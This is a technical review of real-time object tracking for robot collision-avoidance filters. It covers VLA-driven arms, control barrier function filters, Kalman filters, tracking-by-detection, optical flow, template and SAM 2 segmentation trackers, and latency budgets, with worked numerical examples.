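# Real-time object tracking in robot safety systems: latency, occlusion and collision risk

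## What a tracker does in a robot's safety system

Robots use object tracking to avoid collisions. A tracker follows particular objects through a stream of sensor readings and keeps a recent estimate of each one's position. The models that recognise objects in camera images or laser scans often take longer to run than the time available between two motion commands. A tracker needs less computation, so it can keep the estimates current in the meantime. A safety filter then uses them to correct dangerous commands before they reach the motors. If an estimate is wrong, the robot can still hit something even when the filter's calculations are correct.

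A robot arm at a kitchen table might be reaching to put a dish in a rack when someone slides a glass across its path. The arm runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a learned policy that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot motions. The instruction concerns only the dish, so the arm can finish its job while its forearm knocks over the glass. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) starts from this problem. Its safety system is a good example because its parts are separate and Agarwal timed each of them.

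### One cycle from camera to motor

A fixed camera supplies a colour image and a depth image, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel. At the start of the task, a vision-language model receives the colour image and the instruction and returns the name of the object most in need of protection, in this case "glass". The detector, which finds objects in a single image without using earlier ones, receives that name and returns a box around the glass. Software then fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the depth points inside the box, and the system uses this ellipsoid to represent the glass from then on.

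The tracker receives the ellipsoid and each new image it processes. It follows small patches of pixels on the glass from image to image, works out how far they have shifted, and moves the centre of the ellipsoid to match. It does not change the ellipsoid's size or orientation.

Meanwhile, the VLA model receives the camera images and the instruction and returns an action chunk, a short sequence of motions (ten in Agarwal's system) that the robot executes step by step. Before each motion, the safety filter receives the next command in the chunk, the measured position of the arm and the latest ellipsoid. It passes on either the same command or a corrected one. A low-level controller turns that command into joint motion, and the camera records the changed scene.

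### Why the parts run at different rates

One cycle of the loop that sends motion commands is a control step. Agarwal's arm runs at 20 Hz, so a step lasts 50 ms. On a laptop, the parts of the system took these times:

| Part | When it runs | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model that names the hazard | once, at the start | 1,146 ms |
| Detector | once, at the start | 458 ms |
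| VLA model | once per ten control steps | 177 ms |
| Tracker | every fifth control step | 3.1 ms |
| Safety filter | every control step | 2.0 ms |

Naming and detecting the glass takes about 1.6 seconds, or 32 control steps, so that machine could not repeat it at every step, however the software was arranged. The tracker and the filter fit easily within one step.

Action chunks address the same difficulty on the command side. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of a VLA model that should deliver a command every 20 ms but needs 46 ms just to read in its images and instruction. Producing a chunk of many commands per call solves this but slows reactions, because the later commands are based on an old image. With a 177 ms call and ten 50 ms steps, the arm executes commands an average of about 400 ms after the image was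 taken, and the last command more than 600 ms after.

A delay of 100 ms can matter even when objects move slowly. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added 100 ms to the computing time of vision-language-action (VLA) models in simulation. In one task, with a target moving at 10 cm/s, the success rate fell from 71.5% to 40.5%, although the target travels only 1 cm in 100 ms. The experiment measured task completion, not collisions, and part of the drop can also come from the robot pausing while the model computes.

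Some delay comes from outside the models, so a faster model does not remove it. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that on a real robot, an image was about 50 ms old when the control software received it, which is a full control step at 20 Hz. Another 15 ms passed between a command and the resulting motion.

The simplest way to handle a slow detector is to run it once and reuse the result. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS that does this. At the start, a vision-language model picks the one object most likely to obstruct the arm, and the system fits an ellipsoid to it. This is adequate as long as nothing moves. But a glass moving at 5 cm/s, the speed of the moving hazards in Agarwal's simulations, is 30 cm from its recorded position after six seconds. The filter then steers around the glass's old position and no longer keeps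 the arm from hitting the glass.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, avoid this by running a fast segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, at every control step. Perception and filtering together take 49 ms of each 50 ms step on a workstation with two high-end graphics cards. Agarwal's tracker needs far less computing power but updates only every 250 ms.

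The key quantity in both designs is the age of the estimate, which is the time since the measurement it is based on. Latency is the time from a measurement to the moment its result is available or acted on. Age includes that latency and keeps growing until the next update arrives. A position that took 3 ms to compute can be a quarter of a second old when the filter uses it. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the general point that state estimates must account for their age. *Leap-VLA* (2026) applies this idea in a policy where a slow model updates its reading of the scene only occasionally, and a fast controller receives the measured age of that reading as an input.

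### Detection, tracking and prediction

Software for self-driving cars usually treats detection, tracking and prediction as separate jobs. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of driving perception, describes them as a chain. Detection finds the objects in the current sensor data, tracking links them over time and gives each a lasting identity, and prediction estimates where they will go.

A tracker identifies which object in one image is the same as an object in the next. If two identical glasses are on a table, a detector reports two glasses in each image, but its output doesn't link a glass in the first image to a glass in the second. The tracker makes that link, which allows it to calculate each glass's velocity. A glass that moved 2 cm in 100 ms is travelling at 20 cm/s, and if it keeps moving at that velocity, it should be 10 cm further on half a second later. If the tracker confuses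 the two glasses, it will calculate a velocity that neither of them has, and the predicted position will be wrong too.

A track is the tracker's running record of one object. It holds the object's identity and position, and usually its velocity and a measure of uncertainty. Computer vision researchers use the word a little differently. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (Adžemović, 2025) defines a track as all the detections that belong to one object. That definition suits scoring finished videos, but a robot needs the latest entry in time to act on it.

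The same survey names occlusion as the main source of difficulty. Occlusion occurs when something partly or fully blocks a sensor's view of an object. On a robot arm, the arm itself is often the obstruction, since reaching for an object can put the gripper between the object and the camera. When a glass is fully hidden and the detector returns nothing, a tracker can still keep the glass's last position or project it forward with a motion model such as a Kalman filter.

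A filter can also work directly from the current depth image, without tracks. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) points out that an earlier filter of this kind keeps no history, so it cannot measure how fast an obstacle is moving.

### How the safety filter uses the estimate

A safety filter changes a commanded motion as little as possible to keep it within safety constraints. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists applications for safety filters in driving, flight and legged robots. Some filters switch to a separate backup controller when risk gets too high. The arm systems above adjust the command instead. They use a method that Ames, Xu and colleagues developed with cars in mind and described in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

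In its simplest form, the method tracks a single number, h: the gap between the arm and the glass, minus the clearance that the designer requires. With a gap of 12 cm and a required clearance of 4 cm, h is 8 cm. At the edge of the clearance h is zero, and inside it h is negative. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of this kind, non-negative in safe states, whose rate of decrease the controller limits:

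rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The designer chooses the constant α, which Agarwal sets to 10, meaning 10 per second in this example. The gap may then close at up to 80 cm/s when h is 8 cm and up to 20 cm/s when h is 2 cm, but it may not close at all when h is zero. The arm can therefore move quickly far from the glass but has to slow down as it gets close. Park and colleagues use a discrete-time version, in which h after each control step must be at least a fixed fraction of h before it.

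Now suppose that h is 2 cm and the VLA model commands a motion of 40 cm/s towards the glass and 30 cm/s sideways. The first part breaks the 20 cm/s limit. Many other commands would obey it, including standing still. The filter looks for the one closest to the original:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to the limit on h

Here u_policy is the VLA model's command and u is the command the robot will execute. The answer is 20 cm/s towards the glass and 30 cm/s sideways, so the arm slows its approach and keeps the rest of its motion. Minimising a squared difference under linear limits is a quadratic program, which standard software solves in milliseconds. If the original command already obeys the limit, it goes through unchanged. Agarwal's filter handles five such limits at once, one for each ellipsoid that covers part of the gripper, wrist and forearm.

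The tracked velocity matters because h also shrinks when the glass moves towards the arm. If the glass slides towards the arm at 10 cm/s, the arm can move towards the glass at only 10 cm/s without exceeding the permitted closing speed of 20 cm/s. A filter without the glass's velocity would still allow the arm 20 cm/s, and the gap would close at 30 cm/s. Agarwal's constraint has no term for the hazard's velocity and relies on frequent position updates instead, though the paper identifies adding such a term as a way to strengthen the guarantees.

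A filter of this type also does not plan ahead. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a safety filter acts only on the current state and relies on the original controller to make progress. If that controller keeps pushing towards the glass, the arm may hover at the edge of the clearance. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this by adding a preference for commands that lead around the obstacle.

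### Four ways a track can mislead the filter

All of these calculations use the estimated gap. The real gap can differ from it for four reasons.

The tracker's estimate may be out of date. Suppose the estimated gap is 6 cm, so h is 2 cm, but the estimate is a quarter of a second old and the glass has been sliding towards the arm at 20 cm/s. The real gap is now 1 cm. The filter still allows the arm to approach at 20 cm/s, so the arm could hit the glass within 50 ms even if the glass stopped.

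A recently updated track can still be wrong. Noise in the depth image can make the fitted ellipsoid too small, which risks a collision, or too large, which causes needless detours. The tracker's assumptions can also fail. Agarwal's tracker converts image positions into positions in space by assuming that the hazard stays at its original height. If someone lifts a hazard such as a glass, the estimated position drifts from the true one, however often the tracker updates it.

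A missing track is harder to notice. The detector may never have found the glass, or the tracker may have dropped it. The quadratic program then contains no limit for the glass, so the command passes through unchanged, as it would if the table were clear. AEGIS guards only one object per task by design, so a second glass gets no protection.

Finally, the track may be attached to the wrong object. This can happen when two objects pass close to each other or one hides the other, an error called an identity switch. The track can also be wrong from the start. In six of Agarwal's 624 simulated episodes in one test, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded some other object. Designing a tracker to handle occlusion does not necessarily prevent identity switches. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) reports that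 one such tracker had the most identity switches of those compared on two pedestrian videos. If the filter guards a single object, a switch leaves the real hazard unguarded. If it guards everything in view, each object still has a track, but the track may have another object's size or velocity.

Standard tracking scores measure only part of what a robot's safety system needs from a tracker. Adžemović's list of error types includes missed objects, position errors, identity switches and false tracks of objects that do not exist. False tracks mostly make a robot stop or swerve unnecessarily. The list does not include late results, so a tracker can rank first on a video benchmark and still be too slow for a robot.

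### Arms, mobile robots, drones and cars

Timing requirements are easiest to meet for robot arms. Objects around an arm often move slowly, a fixed camera can cover the workspace, and the arm can usually stop and hold its position. However, the arm can block its own camera's view, and any of its links, not only the gripper, can hit something.

A mobile robot's sensors move with it, so stationary obstacles shift in its images as it drives. The tracker has to separate the robot's own motion from the obstacles' motion.

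Drones face much higher speeds. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) tested a drone against thrown balls at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. At that speed, a ball gets 73 cm closer in 50 ms, the length of one control step of Agarwal's arm. The drone's radar delivers 100 readings a second, and its control loop runs at 200 Hz. Radar measures velocity directly, so the tracker needs fewer readings before the drone can react. The drone dodges sideways because stopping would not help against an approaching ball.

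Cars are heavy and fast, and their stopping distance grows steeply with speed. They often carry several types of sensor, each with its own delay. The racing system in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) merges detections from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its tracker corrects for the time each detection took to arrive.

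## How lightweight trackers carry an obstacle estimate forward

Trackers for robot arms, drones and cars use a few basic methods that need different inputs. A Kalman filter works from measured positions alone. Tracking by detection runs a detector on every video frame and links the detections across frames. Optical flow, template trackers and segmentation models with memory follow the object's pixels, so they need a detector only at the start.

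### Kalman filters

A Kalman filter takes in noisy position measurements and returns a position, a velocity and an uncertainty for each. It alternates between two stages. The predict stage moves the estimate forward under an assumption about the motion, usually that velocity stays constant. The update stage then shifts the estimate towards the new measurement, and the size of the shift depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. Cao, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Observation-Centric SORT*, give the standard equations:

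| Stage | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | x⁻ = F x | predicted position and velocity |
| Predict | P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q | uncertainty of the prediction |
| Update | K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ | gain, the weight on the new measurement |
| Update | x = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻) | corrected position and velocity |
| Update | P = (I − K H) P⁻ | remaining uncertainty |

Here x holds the position and velocity, P their variances and covariance, and z the measured position. F is the motion model, which adds velocity × Δt to the position. H picks out the position, which is the part of x that the detector measures. R is the variance of the detector's error, and Q allows for changes in motion that the model leaves out.

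Suppose a glass slides towards a robot arm whose control loop runs at 20 Hz, so Δt is 0.05 s. After the last cycle, the filter estimates that the glass is 50.0 cm away, with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, and approaching at 20 cm/s, with a standard deviation of 10 cm/s. Assume that these two errors are uncorrelated and that Q is small enough to ignore for one step.

In 50 ms the glass should travel 1 cm, so the predicted distance is 49.0 cm. Because the velocity is uncertain, the variance of the position grows from 0.015² = 0.000225 m² to 0.000225 + 0.05² × 0.1² = 0.00025 m², a standard deviation of 1.6 cm.

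The detector then measures 47.7 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm (a variance of 0.0004 m²). The gain for position is 0.00025 / (0.00025 + 0.0004), or 0.38, so the filter corrects 38% of the 1.3 cm difference and moves its estimate to 48.5 cm. The gain for velocity is 0.77 per second, which raises the estimated approach speed from 20 to 21 cm/s. The new position estimate has a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, smaller than that of either the prediction or the detection.

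The Kalman filter's larger benefit is in the velocity estimate. Cao and colleagues point out that subtracting the last two detections and dividing by the time between them, Δt, amplifies noise at high frame rates, because the variance of the result is 2σ²/Δt², where σ is the standard deviation of the position error. For a 2 cm error at 20 Hz, the standard deviation of the velocity is 57 cm/s, almost three times the speed of the glass. The Kalman filter's estimate is much less noisy because it draws on many past frames.

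The computation is negligible, a few dozen multiplications per object. The filter usually fails when an object's motion changes in a way the model doesn't include. If the glass stops suddenly, the next prediction still moves it 1 cm, and each update removes only part of the error. A larger Q makes the filter react faster, but it also lets more of the detector's noise into the estimate.

A racquetball is an extreme case for a tracker because it changes direction several times a second. Singh, Gottumukkala and Maida (2025), in *An Analysis of Kalman Filter Based Object Tracking Methods*, tested five trackers built on Kalman filters on this case, all with the same detector. The average position error was 31 pixels for the most accurate and more than 100 pixels for the least accurate. Some of this error comes from frames in which the detector missed the ball, so the constant-velocity assumption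 doesn't explain all of it.

When no measurement arrives, the filter can run the predict stage alone, which is called coasting. The error in its estimate grows with every step.

### Tracking by detection

Tracking by detection matches measurements to objects for every object in view, which a Kalman filter does not do. It takes boxes from a detector, each with a confidence score, and outputs boxes with lasting identities.

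The usual starting point is SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, built almost entirely from older parts. Each track holds the centre of a box in the image, its area, its aspect ratio, and the rates at which the centre and area change. For every new frame, SORT goes through the same routine:

1. A Kalman filter predicts where each track's box should now be.
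2. The tracker computes the overlap between every predicted box and every detected one.
3. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap. The tracker rejects pairs that overlap too little.
4. Each matched detection updates its track's Kalman filter.
5. Each unmatched detection starts a new track, with zero velocity and a large velocity uncertainty. A new track must match further detections during a trial period before it counts.
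6. The tracker deletes tracks that have gone too long without a match.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of the same size have an IoU of 0.67 if one is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, and 0.2, a typical cut-off, if it is shifted by two thirds. A narrow object can therefore lose its track if it moves unpredictably by less than its own width between frames. A slow detector makes this more likely because the object has more time to move.

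SORT runs at 260 Hz on one core of a 2.5 GHz Intel i7 processor, excluding detection time. Its tracking quality depends heavily on the detector. When Bewley and colleagues replaced an older pedestrian detector with a neural network, SORT's accuracy score on their validation videos rose from 15.1 to 34.0.

SORT deletes a track after a single frame without a match. Bewley and colleagues chose this because constant velocity is a poor predictor and because they didn't aim to recognise returning objects. This is a bad default for a robot because one missed detection removes the obstacle from the safety filter's input. When the obstacle is detected again, it has a new identity and no velocity estimate, and it must complete another trial period.

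#### What ByteTrack changed

Most trackers before 2021 discarded detections with low confidence scores, since many of them are background. But partly hidden objects also get low scores. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a pedestrian's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then 0.1 as someone else walks in front. A tracker with a threshold of 0.5 would discard the last two detections and lose the pedestrian while they are hidden.

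ByteTrack first pairs tracks with high-score boxes, then tries to pair the leftover tracks with low-score boxes. A low-score box that lies where a track should be probably shows the tracked object, partly hidden, and the tracker discards the other low-score boxes as background. Only high-score boxes can start new tracks. On validation videos from MOT17, a standard set of pedestrian footage, ByteTrack made 159 identity switches, compared with 291 for SORT.

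ByteTrack also keeps lost tracks for 30 frames, about a second of ordinary video, so an object that reappears within that time can regain its identity. However, it leaves lost tracks out of its output, so a safety filter that reads only the output would treat a hidden glass as absent, even though the tracker still holds a prediction for it. A robot that uses ByteTrack should therefore pass lost tracks to the filter as well.

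Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, got slightly better scores when new tracks became active after a trial period of two frames instead of three. With a 5 Hz detector, three frames take 400 ms from the first detection to the last. A robot may do better to slow down for unconfirmed tracks, since a false alarm delays it only briefly.

#### Appearance and camera motion

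Trackers can also compare what objects look like. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) introduced DeepSORT, which adds a neural network to SORT. The network turns the contents of each box into a list of numbers, and the tracker matches boxes with similar lists. DeepSORT had 45% fewer identity switches than SORT.

Zhang and colleagues found that Kalman prediction failed on BDD100K, a set of driving videos with a low frame rate and large camera motion, and they turned it off for those videos. Adding appearance matching cut identity switches on them from 27,902 to 9,140. It also slowed the tracker from 29.6 to 11.8 frames per second on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics card.

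A tracker can't use appearance to tell apart objects that look alike, such as identical glasses on a table. Yang and colleagues tested their tracker on DanceTrack, a set of videos in which groups of similarly dressed dancers cross paths. The tracker scored 31.6 when it matched by appearance alone, 60.2 when it matched by position, and 62.9 when it combined the two.

#### Which trackers lead in 2025 and 2026

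These scores are HOTA values, which combine detection accuracy with identity consistency on a scale from 0 to 100. Adžemović collected results up to June 2025, and *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) adds those of a newer tracker, HyperSSM. MOT20 contains denser crowds than MOT17.

| Tracker | MOT17 | MOT20 | DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 63.1 | 61.3 | 53.6 |
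| BoostTrack++ | 66.6 | 66.4 | – |
| CoNo-Link (needs the whole video) | 67.1 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| MOTRv2 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 73.4 |
| HyperSSM | 66.9 | 65.2 | 65.7 |

Pedestrian tracking has improved slowly. HyperSSM scores less than four points higher on MOT17 than ByteTrack, which was published about four and a half years earlier. *SAMOFT* (2026), which adds segmentation and pixel motion to an existing tracker, gained 0.8 points on the same benchmark. On DanceTrack, where people turn and cross unpredictably, models that learn to link objects across frames, such as MOTRv2, lead by a wide margin. Part of MOTRv2's lead comes from a better detector, and Adžemović considers such models too slow for real-time use.

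Trackers are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own detector settings. Yang and colleagues therefore added one component at a time to a SORT-like tracker and tuned each fairly. ByteTrack's two-pass matching was the best matching strategy, but it raised the MOT17 score only from 68.9 to 69.4. Plain IoU was the best all-round overlap measure. An alternative that measures distance in units of the Kalman filter's uncertainty cut the DanceTrack score from 58.2 to 31.8.

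ByteTrack is still a reasonable choice for a robot in 2026. *ByteTraX* (2026) lists it among the most widely used trackers but reports that it too often gives an object a new identity, mainly when the detector's confidence fluctuates.

The benchmarks show people, but a robot arm may have to avoid a mug or a bottle. Their bounding boxes are also in pixels, while a safety filter needs positions in metres. A depth camera or lidar can supply the distance, and the Kalman filter can then run on 3D positions.

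### Sparse optical flow

Optical flow is the motion of brightness patterns from one image to the next. Sparse optical flow takes two images and a few dozen selected points on an object, and measures each point's shift in pixels. The method works for any object with enough visible texture, whether or not a detector can classify it.

Most systems use a method that Bruce Lucas and Takeo Kanade published in 1981. It assumes that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. For a small shift of dx pixels to the right and dy pixels down, this gives one equation per pixel:

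Ix × dx + Iy × dy + It = 0

Ix and Iy are the rates at which brightness changes horizontally and vertically across the image, and It is the change in a pixel's brightness between the two images. If brightness rises by 10 units per pixel towards the right, and a pixel becomes 20 units darker, the pattern has moved 2 pixels to the right.

One equation can't determine two unknowns, so the method assumes that all pixels in a small patch move together. A patch of 15 × 15 pixels gives 225 equations, and least squares finds the shift that best fits them. This fails on a blank surface, where Ix and Iy are close to zero. It also fails on a straight edge, because sliding along the edge doesn't change the image. A plain white mug has few usable patches, and a clear glass is even harder to track because its patches partly show whatever is behind it.

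#### From points to one displacement

Some points will drift off the object, perhaps onto the background or onto an arm that passes in front. Agarwal's tracker filters these out in several ways. At the start, it keeps only points whose depth agrees with that of the object's centre. After each update, it runs a forward-backward check, which follows each point from the old image to the new one and back again. The tracker drops any point that doesn't return close to where it began.

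The tracker then takes the median shift of the remaining points. If seven points moved 12 pixels and two stuck to the background, the median is 12 pixels, while the mean would be 9.3. Agarwal measures each point's shift from its position at the start of the task, which avoids accumulating errors over many small estimates.

#### From pixels to metres

A shift in pixels doesn't determine a shift in metres, because a nearby object moves further across the image than a distant one. If the depth is known, the sideways shift is:

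shift in metres = depth × shift in pixels / focal length in pixels

For an object 0.9 m from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a shift of 12 pixels in the image corresponds to a movement of 1.8 cm. Reading the depth again in every frame would let the tracker detect an object moving towards the camera or rising off the table, but noise in the depth image would make the estimated position jump around.

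Agarwal's tracker instead assumes that the object stays at a fixed height. It draws a line from the camera through the object's new position in the image and finds where the line crosses a horizontal plane at the original height. It then adds the change in this crossing point to the centre of the original ellipsoid, so a constant error in the projection cancels out. The estimate is steady as long as the object slides, but if the camera looks down at 30° and someone lifts the object by 10 cm, the estimate is about 17 cm too far from the camera.

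An update takes a few milliseconds on a laptop processor, as the first section showed. Flow needs little computation partly because it doesn't revise the object's shape when the object turns or detect a second obstacle entering the scene.

### Template trackers

A template tracker stores a small picture of the object and searches for it in each new image, in an area around the last known position. It returns the best-matching location and a score. A common score is normalised correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an unrelated patch. Uniform changes in brightness and contrast do not affect it.

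The amount of computation depends on the search area. Checking a 40 × 40 pixel template at every position within 20 pixels of the last one takes 1,681 comparisons of 1,600 pixels each, or about 2.7 million multiplications. An ordinary processor can do that within a control step. Doubling the search distance almost quadruples the computation.

A flow tracker tends to drift gradually, and once its points are on the background, it has no way to return them to the object. A template search can find the object again because it compares against a fixed image. Agarwal combines the two methods. When the object no longer looks enough like the original, the system holds the last accepted position and searches for the template nearby. If it finds a match, it gives the flow tracker a new set of points.

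A tracker that matches a fixed template struggles when the object's appearance changes. A bottle no longer matches its template once its label faces away or it moves much closer to the camera. The tracker could replace the template regularly, but then each small misalignment becomes part of the new template, which can drift onto the background.

### Video segmentation with memory

Meta's SAM 2, a segmentation model released in 2024, marks an object's pixels throughout a video after a single click, box or mask in one frame. It doesn't need training on the object's category. A robot can also combine the resulting mask with a depth image to get the object's current shape, which optical flow does not provide, and fit a new ellipsoid after the object turns.

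SAM 2 keeps a memory bank of features from the frame the user marked and a queue of recent frames. *Efficient Memory-Constrained Video Object Segmentation via Subspace Optimization* (Le, Nguyen and Tartaglione, 2026) describes how the model processes each new frame. A large image encoder turns the frame into features, memory attention compares these with the memory bank, and a decoder produces the mask. Another encoder then stores the result for later frames.

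The memory lets the model follow an object whose appearance changes gradually, where a fixed template would fail. But according to *SAM-I2V* (2025), SAM 2 draws on only six past frames. A robot that processes every frame at 20 Hz replaces all six in 300 ms. If the object disappears for longer than that, the marked frame is the only one left in memory that shows it, so recognition depends on a view that may be quite old.

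Accuracy varies greatly with the scene. Le and colleagues score models out of 100 by how well the mask matches the object's area and outline. The "base plus" size of SAM 2.1 scored 89.7 on DAVIS 2017, an established test set, but 43.3 on MOSEv2, a test set designed around complex scenes. Robot workspaces with clutter and moving arms may be closer to MOSEv2.

#### What each frame costs

*Lean-SAM2* (2026) identifies the image encoder and memory attention as the main costs. The lighter successors attack one or both. EdgeTAM compresses the memory into short summaries, which requires training a new model. *Efficient-SAM2* (2026) sends background regions through a cheaper path and compares the new frame only with the most relevant parts of memory. Le and colleagues tested them on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card with 40 GB of memory:

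| Model | Average accuracy | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 80.7 | 17.1 GB |
| SAM 2.1 large | 76.0 | 15.0 GB |
| SAM 2.1 base plus | 74.3 | 13.7 GB |
| Efficient-SAM2 (base plus) | 70.7 | 22.8 GB |
| EdgeTAM | 70.4 | 12.5 GB |

EdgeTAM uses 9% less memory than SAM 2.1 base plus but is almost four points less accurate. Efficient-SAM2 uses more memory than the model it is meant to accelerate, because it keeps a reduced copy of the memory beside the full one. It also ran about 30% slower than that model in Le and colleagues' speed tests on an RTX 3090 desktop card and an older Tesla P100. This result is a reason to time these models on the intended hardware before choosing one.

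Storage also grows with running time in the implementations that Le and colleagues tested. SAM 3 accumulated 4.6 GB of stored features over 1,500 frames, or 75 seconds at 20 Hz. Their method compresses each stored frame without retraining the model, and with SAM 2.1 it reduces storage by about 18% over the same number of frames. A robot that works for hours would still have to delete old entries.

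There is less evidence on embedded hardware. Le and colleagues ran three sizes of SAM 2.1 on an Nvidia Jetson Orin with 8 GB of memory, a common robot computer. Their compression cut the memory bank by up to 23% and energy use by up to 3%. The test clips had 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds at 20 Hz. The study shows that the models fit on such a computer, but not that they can produce a mask within a 50 ms control step.

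### Tracking or detecting again

With a fast enough detector, a robot could run detection on every frame without flow or templates. The detector's speed depends mainly on what it has to recognise. ByteTrack's detector, trained on pedestrians, takes 18 to 30 ms per frame on a V100, depending on image size, and matching adds about 4 ms, so both fit within a 50 ms step.

Smaller computers can use smaller detectors, but tracking is somewhat less accurate. On the MOT17 validation videos, ByteTrack's matching method scored 75.3 with the detector YOLOX-M and 64.4 with YOLOX-Nano, which needs about a thirtieth of the computation. Both scores use an older accuracy measure called MOTA.

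Detectors that can find any object from its written name are much slower, as the timings of Agarwal's system showed. One run of that system's detector also uses 149 times as much energy as a flow update.

Repeated detection has one clear advantage over flow and template tracking. Its errors don't build up, because each is largely independent of the one before. After a minute of tracking, a flow tracker's estimate may be several centimetres from the object, with nothing in its output to reveal the error.

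However, repeated detection causes jitter. Each detection crops a slightly different part of the depth image, so the fitted ellipsoid changes size and orientation even when the object is still. The safety filter then responds to changes that never happened. Agarwal found that, with a stationary hazard, regular refitting raised the collision rate by 8.8 percentage points compared with fitting once at the start. A Kalman filter on the ellipsoid's size and position would smooth out some of this jitter, but it would also slow the response to real changes.

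A tracker also has to match each new detection to the right object. Agarwal's refitting variant accepted a new detection only if it was within 5 cm of the last accepted one, to avoid jumping to a different object. But when the hazard had moved further than that, the rule rejected correct detections and kept the old position. The system accepted at least one update in only 184 of 624 episodes, and its collision rate was 30.1%, against 30.3% for an estimate that never changed. This result reflects the matching rule more than repeated detection in general. A rule that compared detections with a predicted position, as SORT does, might have accepted many of the correct detections that this one rejected.

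A slow detector combines well with optical flow. The detector can run in the background every second or so, correcting accumulated drift and finding new obstacles, while flow updates the obstacle's position between detections. To limit jitter, the system can keep the obstacle's original shape unless several detections in a row agree on a different one.

### Choosing a tracker for the robot and obstacle

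Sparse flow, with a template search to recover lost tracks, is the natural choice for a robot arm with a fixed camera and one everyday object sliding on a table. It doesn't need training on the object's category, and it leaves the graphics processor free for the VLA model. It works better on labelled bottles and printed boxes than on plain or transparent objects. Tracking by detection is safer where people can reach into the workspace, because it detects new arrivals and fast detectors for people already exist.

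Objects that turn, bend or change hands, such as a bag or a cloth, need segmentation with memory if the robot has the computing power. A lightweight tracker can follow the object between masks.

Mobile robots and cars have to track many objects with a moving camera. Tracking by detection suits them if the tracker corrects for their own motion before it predicts. Adžemović reports that this correction adds 1.0 to 1.5 HOTA points on MOT17. Matching positions on the ground instead of boxes in the image also helps. UCMCTrack, which does this, was the best tracker on DanceTrack among those that link separate detections as the video arrives.

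Tracking a thrown ball depends mainly on a good motion model and frequent measurements. A Kalman filter that includes gravity can predict free flight from radar or depth readings, but it needs fresh measurements after every bounce.

Flow, template and mask methods give an obstacle's position but no smoothed velocity. Running those positions through a Kalman filter would supply a velocity that a safety filter can use, with almost no extra computation.

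## The latency budget and how old an estimate may be

A tracked position shows where an obstacle was when the sensor measured it. By the time the robot responds, both the obstacle and the robot have usually moved. The designer has to add up the delays between measurement and response, then either leave enough distance to cover them or limit the robot's speed.

### From exposure to braking

The delay begins when the camera collects the light for an image and ends when the robot starts to slow down. In between, a typical system goes through six steps:

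1. The camera reads out the image and sends it to a computer.
2. The detector or tracker calculates the obstacle's position.
3. The tracker may wait for further measurements before it confirms a new object or trusts its velocity.
4. The finished estimate waits for the next control step.
5. The safety filter calculates a command and sends it to the robot.
6. The motors or brakes respond.

*F2F-AP* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured such delays on robots that grasp moving objects. An image was about 125 ms old when the learned policy received it, the policy took about 200 ms to compute its actions, and the low-level controller added up to 50 ms, for a total of up to 375 ms. In one task the robot had to grab a toy car moving at 25 cm/s, which travels about 9 cm in that time. The robot could grasp the car only within a 5 cm stretch, so aiming at its last observed position would miss.

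If the model runs on another computer, the network adds delay. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists delay estimates for the VLA model π0. These include computing and network time but not camera or motor delays.

| Where the model runs | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| On the robot (Nvidia Jetson Thor) | 53 ms |
| On a nearby data-centre card, over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
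| On a nearby data-centre card, over 4G | 73 ms |
| In the cloud, over 4G and a slow connection | 273 ms |

A remote computer can therefore be several times faster than the robot's own or several times slower, depending mostly on the connection.

### Latency and frame rate

Suppose a tracker delivers each result a time L after the exposure, and a new result arrives every P. An estimate is L old when it arrives. The robot has to use it until the next one arrives, so it is L + P old just before it is replaced.

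Latency and frame rate together determine how old an estimate may be. If a tracker takes 3 ms but runs only every 250 ms, its estimates can be up to 253 ms old. If a tracker takes 200 ms but delivers a result every 50 ms by working on several images at once, its estimates can be up to 250 ms old. Developers who report only the first tracker's latency or only the second's frame rate make the tracker look better than it is. One dropped frame raises the maximum age from L + P to L + 2P, where L is the latency and P is the time between results.

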